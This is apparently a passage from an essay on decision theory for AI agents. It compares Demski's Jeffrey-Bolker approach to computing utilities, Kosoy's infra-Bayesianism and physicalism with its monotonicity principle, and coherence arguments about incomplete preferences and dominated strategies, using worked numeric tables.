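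The other difficulty is that some utility functions can't be computed. Suppose the agent that wants a button pressed, and doesn't care when, values pressing it at 10 and never pressing it at −10. One can write each possible history as a series of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program can recognize a history worth 10 when it reaches the 1, but it can never establish that a history consists only of zeros, because the next digit might be a 1. The utility function is therefore uncomputable, and reductive utility rules it out.

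Demski points out that the agent needs only a credence that it will ever press the button, not an evaluation of a whole history. Suppose that credence starts at 0.5, with 1/4 for pressing it on the first day, 1/8 for the second, and so on.

| Days without a press | Credence that it will ever press | Desirability of its situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 0.11 | −7.8 |
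| 10 | 0.001 | −9.98 |

Every number in the table is easy to compute. Since pressing the button now is worth 10, the agent presses it at once.

In a review of the essay, Kosoy accepts that utilities over physical worlds are a real problem for an agent whose understanding of physics changes. But she thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how desirabilities should change as the agent learns. She also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions.

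Her counterexample shows that the table above depends on a convenient choice of credences. Suppose that coin tosses select a random program at the start, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite series of days by running the possible programs for that many steps. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The desirability of the agent's situation is therefore uncomputable too. This is a strong reply to the argument from computation, but it doesn't affect Demski's point that an agent can have preferences about tables without a utility function over particles.

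### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

Kosoy prefers to keep the utility function and change the probabilities. In infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. The agent finds the lowest expected utility of each act across the distributions in the set, then chooses the act whose minimum is highest.

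Suppose the agent considering the new decision procedure thinks the probability that it would work is between 0.5 and 0.9. Success is still worth 5 and failure −10, while keeping the old procedure is worth −2.

| Probability that the new procedure works | Value of adopting it | Value of keeping the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | −2 |

An agent with a single credence of 0.7 would adopt the new procedure. An agent with a range of credences, using the worst-case rule, compares −2.5 for adopting with −2 for keeping the old procedure, and keeps the old one. If it could raise the lower limit of its range to 0.6, the worst case for adopting would be −1, and it would adopt. This range differs from the freedom in Jeffrey's theory, where every permitted probability function leads to the same preferences.

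Although it looks pessimistic, the rule provides a guarantee for agents too small to have a true hypothesis about their world. Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* describes an agent that sees one bit a day. It has a correct hypothesis about the even days but none about the odd days. If it assumes that the odd bits are fair coin tosses and they aren't, the mistake can prevent it from learning the pattern on the even days. An agent that allows any probabilities on the odd days avoids this. As long as the truth is in its set, its expected utility is at least the minimum it calculated.

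Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* applies this approach to an agent that has to find itself in the world. AIXI's hypotheses describe what AIXI will observe, which can make absurd ideas look simple. Kosoy imagines someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. A hypothesis about the camera's signals needs only a few extra bits to include "the laws of physics change when every pixel is black", but a hypothesis about the whole universe would need a great many to single out that camera.

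The physicalist agent therefore starts with descriptions of the universe, combined with beliefs about the results of computations. It knows its own program and looks for places where that program runs:

1. It supposes that its program, on seeing a red room, would raise its left hand.
2. It then supposes that the program would raise its right hand instead.
3. If the universe would look different in the two cases, the universe is running the program with a red room as its input. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the agent will see one.

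The agent's utility function depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. An agent that wants paperclips has to value programs that simulate a world containing paperclips, and it can't distinguish a simulated paperclip from a real one. But its utility function still applies if the physics changes, because the same programs can run on particles, fields or strings.

Kosoy concedes that the original theory had a serious drawback, which she calls the monotonicity principle. The agent can never prefer that a program not run. A more detailed description of the universe could always reveal more programs, so the agent can never be certain that a given program isn't running. If it dislikes a program, its worst case is that the program is already running.

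Suppose an agent values running a simulation of a person in pain at −50, and running it would also produce a benefit of 1. An agent that was sure the simulation wasn't already running would refuse. The physicalist agent assumes that the −50 applies whether or not it runs the simulation, so it runs it to gain 1. In the interview, Kosoy calls the principle the most controversial part of the framework and says she doesn't yet understand it well.

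*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle by changing how the agent infers which programs are running. Roughly, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which no more computations run than its beliefs require. The agent can then conclude that a program isn't running, and prefer that it not run.

With this repair, ruling out some possibilities about physics and computation can add possibilities about which programs are running, though it never should. For example, an agent that starts with no idea how computations relate to physics confidently concludes that they are unrelated. If it then narrows its beliefs to a single result for a computation, it concludes that the computation is running, which it had just ruled out. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also acknowledges that the theory still lacks an account of how physicalist agents learn. Kosoy had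 criticized the Jeffrey-Bolker framework for a similar omission, so neither approach yet provides a complete method for an agent whose picture of the world changes.

### Coherence without a utility function

Demski's preferred version has no utility function. The agent has expectations about value and may revise them in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit, much as a logical inductor revises its prices. Coherence then replaces the utility function, so the proposal depends heavily on how much coherence requires.

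Many writers on AI have argued that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. It then has A again, but $3 less than if it hadn't traded.

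The example is convincing, but no known theorem establishes the general claim. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker don't show that violating an axiom leads to a loss. Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they constrain credences rather than preferences. The complete class theorem shows that any undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, but it assumes that the agent can already rank everything.

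That assumption, called completeness, is the weak point. Suppose an agent is choosing between a cautious decision procedure A and a bold one B, and prefers neither. It isn't indifferent, because fixing a small bug in one of them wouldn't make the agent prefer that one. Let A− be A with a small extra bug. The agent might swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and then swap B for A−, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. It would then have A− when it could have kept A.

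The agent can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up A, it refuses A−. This rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided its preferences aren't cyclic and it can foresee the trades. So the argument from dominated strategies doesn't show that a rational agent must have a complete ranking, or the utility function that would follow from one.

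However, the rule works only if the agent remembers what it turned down. An agent that rewrites itself must pass a record of those options to its successor, or the successor may accept A−. Incomplete preferences must also still meet some coherence requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules. The agent above passes this test because it could rank B above A, below A−, or between them, but an agent with circular preferences fails.

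One can also ask for coherence between an agent's decisions, meaning that its choices at different times don't work against each other. A natural test rejects a set of choices if another set would be better from the point of view of at least one decision and no worse from that of any other. This rules out pressing the red button twice for $5 when pressing green twice would have earned $10, since green is better on both occasions. But the test doesn't determine whether an agent should pay $10 after a coin lands heads if, after tails, a predictor would have rewarded it for being disposed to pay. Paying looks better before the toss but worse after heads.

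The same gap appears when an agent can change its values. The test permits both making goods, which is better by the agent's present utility function, and idling, which is better by its later one. Coherence also does not guarantee that an agent achieves what it values. Demski acknowledges that if there is a benefit in waiting, an agent of the preferred kind could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually. The agent would remain coherent because no finite number of days would refute that expectation.
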